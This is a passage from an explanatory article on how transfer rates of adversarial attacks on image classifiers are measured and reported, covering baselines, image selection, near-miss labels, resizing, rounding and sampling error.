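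If the clean error is 38%, I-FGSM raises it by less than two points, to 39.7%. GRA, one of the stronger gradient attacks, raises it by about 12 points, to 49.7%. OPS raises it by 23 points, to 60.9%, so it makes the target misclassify at least 37% of the images it had classified correctly. The real effect of OPS on this target may therefore be more than ten times that of I-FGSM, although its raw rate is only about one and a half times as high.

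### The images decide as much as the models

Transfer rates give little information about whether a single image fools many models. Yu and colleagues counted how many of their 18 models each adversarial image fooled, and how often an image fooled all 18. The count includes the source model, so an image that transfers to no other model usually still scores 1.

| Source and attack | Average number of models fooled | Share that fool all 18 |
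| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, PGD | 4.22 | 0.10% |
| ResNet-50, LinBP | 8.29 | 0.52% |
| ResNet-50, SGM | 7.74 | 1.22% |
| ViT-B/16, PGD | 5.11 | 0.40% |
| ViT-B/16, DI | 9.40 | 5.56% |

Adversarial examples rarely fool every model, but they do so much more often than they would if each model failed independently. For DI on the ViT, 278 of the 5,000 images (5.56%) fooled all 17 models, while multiplying the 17 separate transfer rates gives about two in a million. Some images are evidently much easier to attack than others, and largely the same images are easy or hard across models.

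The choice of test images affects measured transfer rates. Adding a few hundred easily attacked images to a test set would raise the rate in nearly every cell of a transfer matrix. Keeping only images that many models classify correctly probably lowers the rates, so the same attack may look weaker in a study that filters with seven models than in one that filters with two.

Filtering can also change how attacks rank. LinBP fools more models on average than SGM, but SGM fools all 18 models more than twice as often. If a test set contained mostly images that resist transfer, the attack that does best on those images would rank first, even if another attack is better on ordinary photographs. Testing all attacks on the same images keeps differences between test sets from skewing the comparison, but it doesn't show that the result holds for other images.

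### Wrong labels that are nearly right

ImageNet has separate labels for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for more than a hundred breeds of dog. An untargeted attack counts as a success whether it changes the prediction from Norfolk terrier to Norwich terrier or to bus, although the first error is harmless in a system that only has to detect dogs.

Older results from Kurakin and colleagues give a rough idea of how common such errors could be. Under FGSM, other models had an average error rate of 51%, but the true label fell outside the top five predictions for only 26% of images. So the true label was still in the top five for about half of the errors, and for 63% of them under I-FGSM. In many of these cases the wrong label is probably not a near-synonym of the true one, so the share of harmless errors is likely lower. The figures also include images that the models would misclassify without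 an attack.

The kind of error depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum and transformation attacks produced wrong labels spread evenly across the classes, while CDA made the model label almost every image "harp". So confusion between similar breeds can't explain much of CDA's success. It could explain more of the other attacks' success, but an even spread of labels doesn't prove that it does.

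In tests on Google Cloud Vision, Zhao and colleagues counted any change of the top label as a success, even when both labels were correct. PGD succeeded on 55 of 100 images by this measure. Researchers could reduce the number of harmless changes counted as successes by grouping similar labels before the test and reporting how often the top label moves to a different group, alongside the ordinary rate.

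### Resizing and rounding

Source and target models often take images of different sizes. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which can cancel a perturbation whose sign changes from one pixel to the next. If an image shrinks to half its width and height, each new pixel averages four old ones. If the perturbation changed each of those four by +16 or −16 at random, the average change has a typical size of 8, half the original. A checkerboard of +16 and −16 would cancel completely, while a broad patch of +16 would survive unchanged.

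The dynamic networks in Yu and colleagues' study seem to show this effect. They report results at a confidence threshold of zero, where the network should stop after processing the shrunken image. Most attacks transferred least at that setting, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the change of scale may be the reason. The exception was TI, which blurs the gradient to produce smoother perturbations, so its lead on dynamic networks may be due more to the chosen threshold than to the type of network.

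Slight resizing weakens an attack less when the perturbation budget is large. One defence tested by Zhao and colleagues resizes and pads the image at random before classification, apparently by the source network itself, and PGD still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Perturbations that only just fool another model are easier to disrupt, so resizing could lower success rates in a transfer test.

Inception v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Wang and colleagues resized all their images to 224 by 224, so Inception v3 received either smaller images than usual or enlarged perturbations. Su and colleagues instead cropped and padded images, which avoids rescaling but removes part of the picture or adds a border. Researchers can measure the effect of any such method by passing the clean images through the same procedure.

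Wang and colleagues also criticize studies that keep adversarial images as decimal numbers instead of saving them as image files. Image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so saving changes each value by up to half a step. If these rounding errors are evenly distributed, their RMSD is about 0.29, which is negligible compared with PGD's 10.0. Rounding matters for perturbations as small as those Xie and colleagues made on detectors, because saving erases any change of less than half a step. JPEG compression can remove more of the perturbation.

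### Sampling error and training runs

A transfer rate $p$ measured on $n$ independently chosen images has a 95% interval of about

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a transfer rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends 9.8 percentage points either way with 100 images, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 5,000. Rates near 0% or 100% have narrower intervals.

Testing two attacks on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because only the images on which their results differ matter. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, PC-I-FGSM fools VGG-16 on 59.1% of images and MI-FGSM fools it on 57.9%, a difference of 12 images in 1,000. If the attacks gave different results on 200 images, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be chance. If they gave different results on only 50, the standard error is 0.7 points and the evidence for a real difference is somewhat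 stronger. Readers can't work out the number of such images from a table of separate success rates.

These intervals account only for the choice of images. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images and found that 16 of the 23 attacks gave identical results each time. The other seven involve random choices, and their rates had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.3 points. None of the original papers on these attacks included a statistical analysis of this kind.

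The repeated runs used the same trained models, so they don't show how much the rates would vary with new ones. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between independently trained pairs of source and target, and a study averages over $m$ such pairs, the variance of its average rate is roughly

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 5 points and the transfer rate is 50%. A study that uses one pair has a standard error of 5.2 points with 1,000 images and 5.05 points with 5,000. Testing five independently trained pairs on the same 1,000 images would reduce it to 2.7 points, so training more models would help far more than adding images.

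Unexplained differences can also appear within a single study. Yu and colleagues report 15.5% in one table and 12.7% in another for the same TI attack from the same ViT to the same dynamic network. Differences of two or three points between attacks on that target therefore deserve little weight unless repeated runs confirm them.

### What a transfer rate needs beside it

A published transfer rate should come with at least the following:

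- **Models:** the exact weights of the source and target, how their developers trained them, and how many independently trained copies the study used.
- **Images:** their number, origin and size, and which models had to classify them correctly before the attack.
- **Measure:** what counted as a success, the denominator, the white-box success rate, and the target's clean error on the same images.
- **Attack:** the budget and its norm, the number and size of the steps, the gradients or image copies per step, and any added momentum.
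- **Distortion:** the average RMSD, and the target's error under random noise of the same RMSD.
- **Processing:** any resizing, cropping, rounding or compression between the attack and the target.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval for the choice of images, and the spread over repeated attacks and training runs.
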